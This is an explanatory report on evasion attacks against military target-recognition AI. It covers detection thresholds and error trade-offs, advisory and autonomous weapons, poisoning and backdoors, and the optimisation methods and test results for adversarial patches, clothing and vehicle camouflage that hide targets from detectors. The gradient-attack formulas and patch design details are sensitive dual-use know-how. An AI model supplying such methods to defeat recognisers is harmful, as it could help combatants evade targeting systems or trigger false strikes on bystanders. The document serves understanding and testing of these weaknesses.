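# Evasion Attacks on Military Target-Recognition AI and What Counts as Adequate Testing

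## How machines recognise military targets and how they can be deceived

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and classify military objects, such as tanks, trucks and soldiers, in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. Armed forces use it to search more imagery than people could look through, and some weapons use it to select targets. The trained software is called a *recogniser*, and the armed force that uses it is the *deployer*. An *opponent* can deceive a recogniser without touching the software, by changing what the sensor picks up. Paint, a printed patch, a garment or a decoy can make the recogniser miss a tank or label a shed as one. Making such a change while the recogniser is in use is an *evasion attack*, and the paint or object used is an *attack pattern*.

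### From sensor to decision

In February 2026 the Swedish company Scaleout Systems described a test flight that illustrates the steps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone flew through snow at about 20 metres per second, carrying a small computer that hobbyists can buy. The computer ran YOLOv8 Nano, the smallest version of a widely used object detector, at 30 images per second.

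The detector receives each image as a grid of numbers. It draws boxes around things in the image and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developers fix the list of possible labels before training, so the detector cannot output "ambulance" if that label is not on the list. A set of 1,700 drone images used in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026), for instance, has "soldier" and "tank" among its labels. A person seen from 100 metres or more covers only a few pixels (Venkat and Anjali, 2026, *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*), so the detector may also have very little information to use.

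The software then discards every detection that scores below the confidence threshold, which *Intelligent ROI-Based Vehicle Counting Framework for Automated Traffic Monitoring* (2026) defines, for traffic cameras, as the minimum score a detection needs to count. Suppose the detector returns "tank, 0.81", "tank, 0.34" and "truck, 0.22". A threshold of 0.30 keeps both tanks, while a threshold of 0.50 keeps only the first. The higher threshold loses a real tank if the second detection was one under a tree, but prevents a false alarm if it was a boulder.

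A score of 0.81 does not generally mean an 81% chance of being right. In the inspection missions that *SAFARI* (2026) describes, the detector gave scores below 0.6 even to well-lit objects in plain view, so the developers set the threshold at 0.12. A threshold is a setting for one model under particular conditions, and a high threshold does not by itself make a system cautious.

The remaining detections go either to a person's screen or to another program. In a separate winter demonstration with a munition from BAE Systems Bofors, Scaleout's software sent them to another program. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located the detected vehicles, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds. A person had pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe. People had also drawn the map the drone relied on, a limit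 that Amir (2026) included in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

### Learning from labelled examples

A target recogniser learns what a tank looks like from labelled images, not from a written description. Developers collect the images, people mark and label the objects in them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to shrink a *loss function*, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, calls this the training stage and distinguishes it from the deployment stage, when the finished model processes new, unlabelled images.

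The procedure favours anything in the images that helps separate one label from another. This could be a turret and tracks, but also a texture, a shadow or the ground where the tanks were parked. The legal scholar Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, notes that a model can be right most of the time while relying on features that are irrelevant or that people cannot perceive. People then find it hard to anticipate its mistakes. For example, a heavy snowstorm may have no effect, while a bumper sticker may ruin the result. In the best-known demonstration, in 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed an object that people saw as a turtle but Google's image classifier labelled "rifle" with around 90% confidence, even after they turned it round. The researchers had designed its surface to carry whatever features the classifier associated with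 rifles.

Military recognisers face an extra difficulty because labelled pictures of military equipment are scarce. The training set in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) holds 360 images for 15 classes of military vehicle, or 24 per class. Civilian data can only partly make up for this shortage. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested eight publicly available detectors on newly collected images of military vehicles, some of them small or partly hidden, and concluded that training on data from the military setting remains crucial.

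An image unlike the training data is *out of distribution*, and camouflage is an easy way to produce one. The vehicle study with 360 training images also included 303 test pictures of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, mostly taken from close by at ground level. The vehicles were generally still in plain view, but the camouflage hid the details that distinguish one type from a similar one, so the vehicles were much harder to identify than to find.

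### The two kinds of error

A *false negative* is a real target that the recogniser misses or labels as something harmless. A *false positive* is a person or object that it wrongly labels as a target; in one of the *SAFARI* missions, the detector labelled rubble from a collapsed building as a human. Engineers count both. With TP for correct detections, FN for false negatives and FP for false positives, *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) uses two measures:

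- false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of real targets missed;
- false discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP), the share of reported targets that are wrong.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Venkat and Anjali measured this trade-off on aerial photographs from mountain search exercises, using YOLO11n, a standard detector, trained to find people. They used a separate set of locations to set two thresholds, one allowing 0.5 false detections per image and the other 1.0, then applied both unchanged to locations new to the detector.

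| Threshold | People found | People missed | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0.87 |
| Lower | 53.1% | 46.9% | 1.68 |

The 1,582 test images showed 3,091 people. The lower threshold therefore found about 250 more people and produced about 1,280 more false detections, roughly five for each extra person. The false discovery rate rose from about 50% to about 62%. A team looking for a lost hiker may find it worthwhile to check five more false alarms to find one more person, but a weapon might strike any of those five.

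Some detectors either miss most objects or raise many false alarms. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) compared models that search for whatever object a user names in words. Some raised few false alarms but found only 0.3% to 3.9% of the objects. The model that reported objects most readily raised 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection. None did well on both counts, and no choice of threshold would fix that. Using a better model can help. When Venkat and Anjali passed the detector's 16 best candidates per image to a larger model for re-scoring, the share of people found rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, with no clear change in false detections.

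The table also shows that both thresholds let through about 1.7 times as many false detections as the researchers had allowed for. In an earlier run, it was more than three times as many. A threshold tuned in one place did not keep false detections within the limit in another. In an experiment cited in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), however, a detector trained on one collection of street scenes and tested on another failed mostly by missing objects. A deployer that moves a recogniser to new terrain therefore cannot assume it knows which type of error will increase, even before an opponent interferes.

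An opponent can benefit from both false negatives and false positives. Kwik gives an example of a false negative, in which uniform patches cause a recogniser to label soldiers as civilians. False positives can draw fire away from the opponent's forces, or make a weapon waste ammunition on worthless buildings or attack the deployer's own vehicles. They can also lead to the deaths of many bystanders, for example if a pattern made the recogniser classify handbags as rifles near a busy market. The attack pattern has to push the recogniser's score below the threshold to hide a target, or above it to create a false one.

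### Advisory systems and autonomous weapons

The consequences of an error depend on how the system's output is used. An advisory system passes its detections to a person, who decides what to do, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target itself after somebody has launched it.

The largest advisory system in the public record is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. It uses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how it can then weigh the available weapons and present a commander with options. Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart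 System* (2026) reported that the number of users had doubled since January to over 100,000. It also reported that a senior Pentagon official credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran.

That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. We can't tell from the figure how many of those targets a recogniser found first, or how long anyone looked at each. But the pace does explain the worry that critics voiced at a hearing in Washington, which Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed the first American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced harm.

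Human review is better at catching false alarms than missed targets. Someone who looks at a turtle flagged as a rifle will see the mistake, but a tank that the recogniser has missed never appears on the list of objects to check. The philosopher David Danks writes in IEEE Spectrum that some surveillance systems do their first filtering on the sensor and may not keep the original image, in which case nobody can go back and check it.

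The clearest case of 2026 involving an autonomous weapon is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* reports that operators programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once close, the drone chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. On this account, the deaths resulted from neither a recognition error nor a human choice of the final target.

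Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators say that no pilot was involved. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) gives their reasons: the drones carried cameras but no antennas, they sent no radio signals, and the unencrypted computer inside held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The article did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, but a missing antenna is hard to reconcile with remote control.

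Many weapons fall between Maven and the Molniya. Both sides in Ukraine already make large-scale use of drones in which a pilot picks the target and the software only keeps the drone locked on to it on its final approach. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor.

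### Evasion and other attacks

Evasion is one of several ways to interfere with a recogniser, which differ in what the opponent must have access to and when. An evasion attack happens while the recogniser is in use and requires access only to the scene. It is a *white-box attack* if the opponent knows the model's internal parameters and a *black-box attack* if not. Some patterns are calculated using a model, while others are guesses, possibly including the stripes painted on trucks in the war in Ukraine.

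*Poisoning* happens earlier, during training, when the opponent slips altered images or false labels into the training data so that the finished model has a built-in fault. This does not always require a break-in. Kwik mentions opponents who leave tampered data on the internet and wait for a careless developer to collect it. The scarcity of military images makes this more plausible because it pushes developers towards outside sources. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of how to detect poisoning in military recognisers, had to build its own collection of 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from online material.

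A *backdoor*, or hidden trigger, combines the two. The opponent first poisons the training data so that the model links some sign to a chosen output, and later shows the sign to the sensor. Until then the model behaves normally and passes ordinary tests. In one experiment that Kwik cites, a program for reading handwritten digits read any digit as "8" whenever a single pixel appeared in the corner of the image. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the research literature that need control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use.

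Jamming and hacking are older methods that do not depend on machine learning. A jammer drowns out the radio signals that a drone uses for control or navigation. A hacker breaks into the computer system and may take control of the weapon. Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. The distinction between these attacks and attacks on machine learning also matters legally, because it bears on who is responsible for the harm. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no control link to jam and steered by stored pictures of the terrain, but they still needed their cameras. As such weapons spread, misdirecting them by altering what the camera records becomes one of the few alternatives to shooting them down.

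Civilian systems have the same weaknesses, but a delivery robot or a traffic camera rarely encounters anyone who has studied how to fool it. Danks points out that militaries most want to use machines where soldiers would be in the most danger, which tends to be where the opponent controls the surroundings. There the opponent can arrange part of the scene in advance, has the time and skill to do it well, and gains from the resulting errors.

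## How an attack pattern is calculated

An opponent with time to prepare a scene can calculate an attack pattern instead of guessing one. An algorithm keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Researchers call the result an *adversarial example*. They first developed the method on image files fed directly into the software, and deceiving a camera with a real object takes several more steps.

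### The optimisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a single problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in the set S

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters and L is the loss. The attacker chooses the change δ from S, the set of allowed changes. Without S the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could defeat a tank detector by replacing the picture of the tank with a picture of a field. Usually S limits the change in each pixel to at most a small amount ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, an ε of 8 means each pixel can become up to 8 levels lighter or darker, which most people would not notice.

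In this version of the problem, any error counts as a success. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "rifle", instead minimizes the loss for that label. Kwik points out that such specific errors are harder to cause and less reliable for an opponent.

To solve the problem, the attacker has to know which way to move each pixel. The *gradient* of the loss, written ∇ₓL, holds one number per pixel, which gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients, so the attacker needs no special tools. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest way to use them, a single step:

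x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel changes by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Pixels with little influence change as much as those with a lot, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and changing one less would not allow another to change more. One such step made a simple classifier misclassify 99.9% of handwritten digits, although people could still read them.

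A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which may change along the way. The repeated version, *projected gradient descent*, takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)))

The clip function brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to within ε of its original value. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, compared the one-step and repeated attacks on small random samples of photographs, with an ε of 16 brightness levels. The classifier still labelled 36% of the images correctly after the one-step attack and 28% after the repeated one. When they instead took repeated steps towards the label the classifier had rated least likely, it labelled only 1% correctly.

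Nobody can be sure that such a search has found the most damaging change. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point mattered by restarting the repeated method 100,000 times for each of several images. The final losses were very close together, with no extreme outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture is based on experiments rather than a proof, and it does not cover attacks that don't use gradients.

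### Why tiny changes add up

A simple linear model shows why the attack is effective. Suppose the model takes a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "tank" if the total is positive.

The attacker changes every input by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 brightness levels out of 255. Inputs with a positive weight go down, and inputs with a negative weight go up. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all of them push the same way:

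10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0

Random noise that alters every pixel by the same amount as the calculated change raises the score at about half the pixels and lowers it at the others, so most of the effect cancels out. The sum of n such random effects typically grows with the square root of n, so the noise here changes the score by about √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. The calculated change has 100 times that effect.

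If the model converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic formula, a score of +1 means a 73% probability of a tank. The calculated change lowers the score to −1, which means a 27% probability. The noise typically changes the probability by less than half a percentage point.

The same gap between calculated and random changes appears in modern recognisers, which are not linear. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) attacked a detector they had trained on infrared video of vehicles, including a T-72 tank. They calculated a single faint overlay from footage shot at 1,500 metres and added it to footage from seven other distances. The overlay cut the detector's accuracy score by 89% on average. Random noise with the same limit on strength cut the score by less than 1%. The overlay with its pixels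 shuffled cut it by 16%, so most of the damage came from how the pixels were arranged.

The overlay covered the whole image, however, including the ground and the sky, so an opponent could not paint it onto a vehicle. To use it, they would have to get into the camera or the link between the camera and the detector.

### From an image file to a physical object

An opponent without that access has to change the scene itself, and the printer and camera then distort the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect by printing attacked images on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone and passing the photographs to the classifier. With the largest ε they tried, printing and photographing the images undid 12.5% of the one-step attacks but 40.4% of the repeated ones. The repeated method, though stronger on digital images, can therefore be weaker on printed ones. The researchers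 suggest this is because it finds subtler patterns, which are more easily destroyed.

Attackers can account for the distortion from printing and photographing an image by including it in the calculation. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), ordinary digital attacks with small limits on how much they could change the image failed once the images were printed and photographed. The researchers then calculated the loss from the classifier's outputs on the photographs. In many cases the classifier then misclassified every photographed image, although the same attacks performed poorly when the digital files were given to it directly.

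The next step is to restrict the change to something an opponent can make. Attackers are usually limited in how much they can change each pixel. With a *patch*, they can change the pixels inside a small area as much as they like but can't change the rest. Brown and colleagues first proposed this in 2017, according to *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022). Such patches tend to be colourful and easy for people to spot, which matters less when software examines the images.

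In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) applied the idea to hiding people. They calculated a patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of the body. They attacked the detector YOLOv2, which gives every candidate box an "objectness" score, an estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object, and a separate score for each label. An attacker can try to lower the objectness score, the "person" score or both.

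The choice made a large difference. The researchers pasted the patches into photographs and counted how many of the people whom the detector had originally found it still found:

| What the patch was designed to lower | People still found |
|---|---|
| Objectness score | 26% |
| Objectness and "person" scores together | 39% |
| "Person" score only | 78% |
| Nothing (random noise) | 87% |

Lowering the "person" score tended to make the detector report a different object. One patch designed to lower both that score and the score for whether a box contains any object came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. To hide something, it works better to make the detector treat the box as empty.

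The patch starts as random colours. The computer pastes it onto many photographs of people, runs the detector, and uses the gradient to adjust the patch's pixels, over and over. The quantity to minimise has three parts:

L = a · L_print + b · L_smooth + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_print is the sum of the distances between each patch pixel's colour and the nearest printable colour. L_smooth measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises fine speckle. The numbers a and b set how much deceptive power the attacker gives up for a pattern that prints well. Sharif and colleagues had used both L_print and L_smooth in 2016 to design spectacle frames that fool face recognition.

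### Averaging over viewing conditions, and the turtle

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail when the object turns or the sun goes in. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by optimising for many viewing conditions at once, a method they call *expectation over transformation*:

maximise the average, over conditions t drawn from T, of log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))

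T is a collection of conditions, such as angles, distances and lighting, and t(x′) is how the altered object x′ looks under one of them. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to y*, the wrong label the attacker wants. In the second term, d measures how different x′ looks from the original object x, and λ sets the weight of that difference. At every step, the computer draws a new batch of random conditions and adjusts the pattern to improve the average result across the batch.

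This method produced the turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. The researchers picked "rifle" at random from the classifier's list of labels, then let the algorithm change only the surface colours of a computer model of a turtle. At each step, a graphics program drew the turtle from new angles and distances and in different light. The researchers also simulated camera noise and errors in the printed colours, because the 3D printer did not reproduce colours consistently.

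They then photographed the printed turtle 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, some other wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball, designed to pass for an espresso, as an espresso in 59 photographs, some other wrong object in 31 and a baseball in 10. The classifier had recognised ordinary prints of both objects every time. The baseball caused some error in 90% of photographs but the intended one in only 59%, which supports Kwik's point about specific errors.

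The turtle showed that a single object can deceive a model from most directions. The test was easier than a battlefield, though, because the researchers had full access to the model and it only had to name the object in a photograph, whereas a target recogniser has to find vehicles in a wide scene. A drawback of the method is that the more conditions a pattern has to work under, the more it generally has to alter the object's appearance.

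A flat patch on a vehicle disappears from view when the camera moves to the other side, so researchers also calculate patterns for the vehicle's entire surface. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses two difficulties with this. A distant vehicle covers few pixels, so each step adjusts only scattered points on its surface. The method therefore spreads each adjustment to nearby points. The gradients from different angles can also conflict, so that improving the pattern from the front makes it worse from the side. To reduce this, the method starts with the angles at which the pattern performs worst and removes the parts of later adjustments that conflict or overlap with earlier ones.

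Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-PGA* that patterns optimised for average performance may stop working at particular angles or in particular light, so they search for the worst conditions and improve the pattern there. They also attribute these failures to simple simulators, which often leave out realistic lighting and the way different materials reflect it. An opponent can only prepare for the conditions that the simulation includes, so a drone that circles its target may still get a clear detection from some direction.

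### What the opponent has to know

The gradient methods are white-box attacks because they need the model's parameters. Van Lier and colleagues list several ways to get these, including an insider, theft over a network and reverse engineering of captured hardware. They consider a successful white-box attack on a military system generally unlikely because of the layers of security around it. But some systems lack those layers. The computers in the recovered Molniya drones were unencrypted, and if a deployer uses a public model without retraining it, the parameters are already public.

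An opponent who can run the recogniser but cannot read its parameters can use a *query-based* attack. The opponent makes small changes to the input, checks whether each one raises or lowers the recogniser's confidence score, and keeps those that help. With enough trials, this gives a rough substitute for the gradient. These scores are hard to get in war. An opponent could query a captured device or a commercial product that both sides have bought, but it can't repeatedly drive a tank past an enemy drone and read the drone's confidence score. Kwik notes that an opponent often can't find out even which label its pattern produced.

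The remaining option is to calculate the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. The tendency of patterns to carry over from one model to another is called *transfer*.

| Attack | What the opponent needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The recogniser's parameters | Someone has to steal, extract or download them |
| Query-based | A copy that it can run and observe | It takes many trials |
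| Transfer | Another model that does a similar job | The pattern may fail on the real recogniser |

Transfer can work well. Kurakin and colleagues showed their printed images to a phone app that ran a different model from the one they had attacked, and the app also mislabelled them. But an attack on a military recogniser may have to transfer in several ways at once. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, distinguishes transfer between model designs, between tasks such as classification and detection, and between models trained on different data. The opponent may not know the target model's design, task or training data.

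Attack patterns sometimes transfer poorly to other detectors or sensors. The patches by Thys and colleagues did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design. In the vehicle experiment by van Lier and colleagues, changing the type of camera removed most of the effect. An overlay calculated for daytime infrared cut the accuracy score by up to 97% on its own kind of footage, but by 39% on night-time infrared and 29% on visible light. The overlay calculated for visible light cut the score on infrared by only 7% by day and 2% by night. A deployer that keeps the type of sensor secret, or uses two types together, may therefore make transfer attacks considerably harder.

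*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that making the pattern stronger, with a larger ε, did more damage to the model used for the calculation but did not improve transfer to others. Attackers can gain more by choosing a better substitute model. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), patterns transferred better when researchers calculated them on models that had been through adversarial training, a defence that uses attacked images to make a model more resistant. Those models relied more on meaningful parts of the object, which other models also use, while ordinary models concentrated on small details specific to each model.

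Attacks are still much more effective when the attacker knows the network's parameters. When Mądry and colleagues tested one of their hardened networks on small colour photographs, it labelled 46% of the images correctly under a strong white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. A test that uses only transfer attacks can therefore make a recogniser look safer than it would be if an opponent captured a copy.

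### Why models are vulnerable

Researchers still disagree about why such small changes work. The reason matters to anyone deploying a recogniser because it affects whether better data could solve the problem and whether different recognisers will share the same weaknesses.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to near-linear behaviour. Developers build neural networks largely from linear parts because these are easier to train, so small changes add up much as they do in the 10,000-input example. The one-step attack treats the model as if it were linear, and its success supports this explanation. Further support comes from a test on a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only to inputs close to particular points. It mislabelled 55% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in those mistakes. A more conventional network mislabelled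 89%, with an average confidence of almost 98%.

The linear explanation also accounts for some transfer, because models that learn the same task would learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues examined attacked digits that both their main network and a second model misclassified. When the second model was a simple linear classifier, it chose the same wrong digit as the main network 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the radial basis function network.

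*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption behind this explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and behave linearly within each one. The paper found that an image and its attacked version lay in different regions, whereas they would lie in the same one if the explanation were strictly true. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Repeated steps work better than a single step, which is further evidence against exact linearity, because in an exactly linear model the first step would already be the best possible. These findings rule out the strict version of the explanation but are compatible with a looser one, in which the model's response is not exactly linear but the small effects still mostly add up.

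Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the cause to the data instead. They argue that images contain patterns that help predict the label, but people don't notice these patterns and small changes can reverse them. Since training favours anything predictive, the model learns these *non-robust features* along with visible ones such as ears and tails.

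"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a main experiment that used a standard collection of small photographs with ten labels. The researchers altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary model gave it a chosen wrong label. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog to a person but count as a cat for the model. They then relabelled that picture "cat" and trained a new model only on pictures changed in this way. In one version, all pictures with the same original label got the same wrong label, so everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The new model still labelled 44% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for normal training, so it must have learned something useful from the tiny alterations.

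This also explains transfer, since models trained on similar images would pick up similar hidden features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five model designs on the relabelled pictures and found that those that learned most from them were also the easiest to deceive with transferred attacks. If they are right, collecting more images of the same kind will not remove the weakness, because the hidden features are useful in those images too. Two armed forces that train recognisers on the same few public collections of vehicle pictures could also end up with the same weaknesses, even if neither has seen the other's software.

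In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how real these features are. They tested them with several ways of learning, including some that do not use labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. In the worst case, models that learned only from non-robust features reached 31% of their accuracy with ordinary images, compared with 79% for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one way of training. They also challenge a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which removing non-robust features from the training images appeared to make models resistant to attack. Much of that resistance disappeared under stronger attacks and other ways of learning.

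The features may not be completely hidden from people, either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they did much better than chance.

A more recent explanation is *superposition*. A network usually represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features have to share space, and changing some of them disturbs others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), researchers made toy models more or less vulnerable by controlling the amount of sharing. They had no way to control it in full-sized models, where they could only show that adversarial training reduces it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make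 a model vulnerable but that models can be vulnerable without it.

These explanations may be compatible. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects hidden features with shared storage. Its experiments used an artificial dataset in which the robust features were known. Adversarial training made the models drop exactly the non-robust features, so they had fewer features to store and shared storage less. Nobody has a comparable list of the features in real photographs, let alone in infrared images of tanks, so it is uncertain how far this result applies to a fielded recogniser.

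## How well attack patterns work on real objects

Researchers have mostly tested attack patterns digitally, by pasting a pattern into a photograph or wrapping it around a 3D computer model. Far fewer have printed a pattern, put it on a person or vehicle and filmed it, and those who did usually filmed only one to three objects. The results vary widely with the target, the camera's position and the AI model under attack.

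Tests of attack patterns commonly report two measures. The *attack success rate* is the share of objects, or of video frames, in which the recogniser misses a target that carries the pattern. *Average precision* (AP) scores the recogniser itself from 0 to 100, rising as it finds more real objects and falling as it raises more false alarms. Both should be compared with results for a plain or random pattern of the same size, since any large sticker hides part of an object and may cause some misses by itself.

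### People on foot

The hand-held patch that Thys and colleagues designed in 2019 was invisible to a camera behind the person holding it. Researchers soon moved the pattern onto clothing. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a 2020 T-shirt designed by Xu and colleagues, who simulated how cloth deforms as the wearer moves.

More recent patterns cover the whole outfit. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated a pattern for a long-sleeved shirt and trousers, using 3D renderings of people in many poses. They made one version using the detector Faster R-CNN and another using YOLOv8, then tested both on eight detectors. The table gives the share of rendered people that each detector missed.

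| Detector tested | Pattern calculated on Faster R-CNN | Pattern calculated on YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 54% |
| YOLOv8 | 66% | 67% |
| Mask R-CNN | 96% | 79% |
| FCOS | 96% | 68% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 58% |
| SSD | 78% | 57% |
| YOLOv9 | 56% | 14% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 25% |

Detectors rarely miss these people when their clothes lack an effective pattern. When Yan and colleagues covered the clothes with copies of the 2019 patch, YOLOv9 missed only 0.12% of the people.

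Attack patterns usually work less well when the opponent doesn't have the target model and has to make them on a substitute. The pattern made on Faster R-CNN hid 93% of people from that detector and an average of 75% from the other seven. For the YOLOv8 pattern, the figures were 67% and 51%. But against YOLOv8, the Faster R-CNN pattern did almost exactly as well as the one made on YOLOv8 itself. An opponent who picks a good substitute may therefore lose little by not having the real model, although these are all public detectors trained on similar photographs.

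Yan and colleagues then printed the Faster R-CNN version on real clothes and used a drone to film one person wearing them. They ran the video through five of the detectors and report that the pattern stayed effective as the pose, angle and distance changed. They show the success rates only in a chart, and their description of the test doesn't include the drone's altitude or a result for ordinary clothes. The renderings they used to calculate the pattern showed people from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, which is roughly the side view from a low drone. The pattern may work much less well from overhead.

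Bright patterns are also a problem for soldiers because people notice them. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a paper by Fraunhofer researchers, therefore uses fixed camouflage palettes such as "Sahara" and "Forest Spring". Its algorithm changes only the positions of 256 points that determine where each patch of colour lies. The result looks like the angular "splinter" camouflage that some armies have worn.

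In tests on computer-rendered people, those wearing random patterns were fairly easy to detect, with an average precision (AP) of 59 to 70 depending on the palette. When they wore calculated patterns in the same colours, the AP was 26 to 29. The comparison is a good one because the two sets of clothes differed only in how the colours were arranged. The calculated patterns were made using one version of YOLOv10 but also worked on other YOLO models, cutting the AP by 18 to 51 points depending on the model, and by 37 on average.

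The effect depended on how much of the clothing the pattern covered and on its colours. When the researchers pasted a pattern of this kind onto people in ordinary photographs as a patch, instead of filling their clothes with it, the AP fell only from 45 to about 40. Swapping the palette while keeping the shapes removed nearly all of the effect, and changing the brightness of one green raised the AP by about 17 points. Mud, sunlight and repeated washing all change the colour of cloth, so a uniform might lose its effect in the field even if it was made in the right colours. The researchers have not yet printed the pattern.

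### Ground vehicles

Vehicles are rigid, which makes attack patterns easier to calculate, and they have more surface to paint. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* mentions a 2022 camouflage that worked on a 3D-printed vehicle but looked suspicious to people.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, try to avoid this. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs so that they match the scene and fool a detector. One version makes the vehicle look like the ground right around it. The other makes it look like something common in that kind of scene, such as grass beside a highway, so that it would not need repainting at every stop.

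The digital results are among the strongest in the recent literature. The team calculated the following AP figures on Faster R-CNN, averaging the two versions.

| Detector | Aerial photos, before | Aerial photos, after | Ground-level photos, before | Ground-level photos, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (known) | 98 | 23 | 86 | 16 |
| ViTDet (unknown) | 98 | 34 | 91 | 40 |
| YOLOv5 (unknown) | 97 | 32 | 88 | 30 |
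| YOLOv8 (unknown) | 95 | 19 | 91 | 39 |

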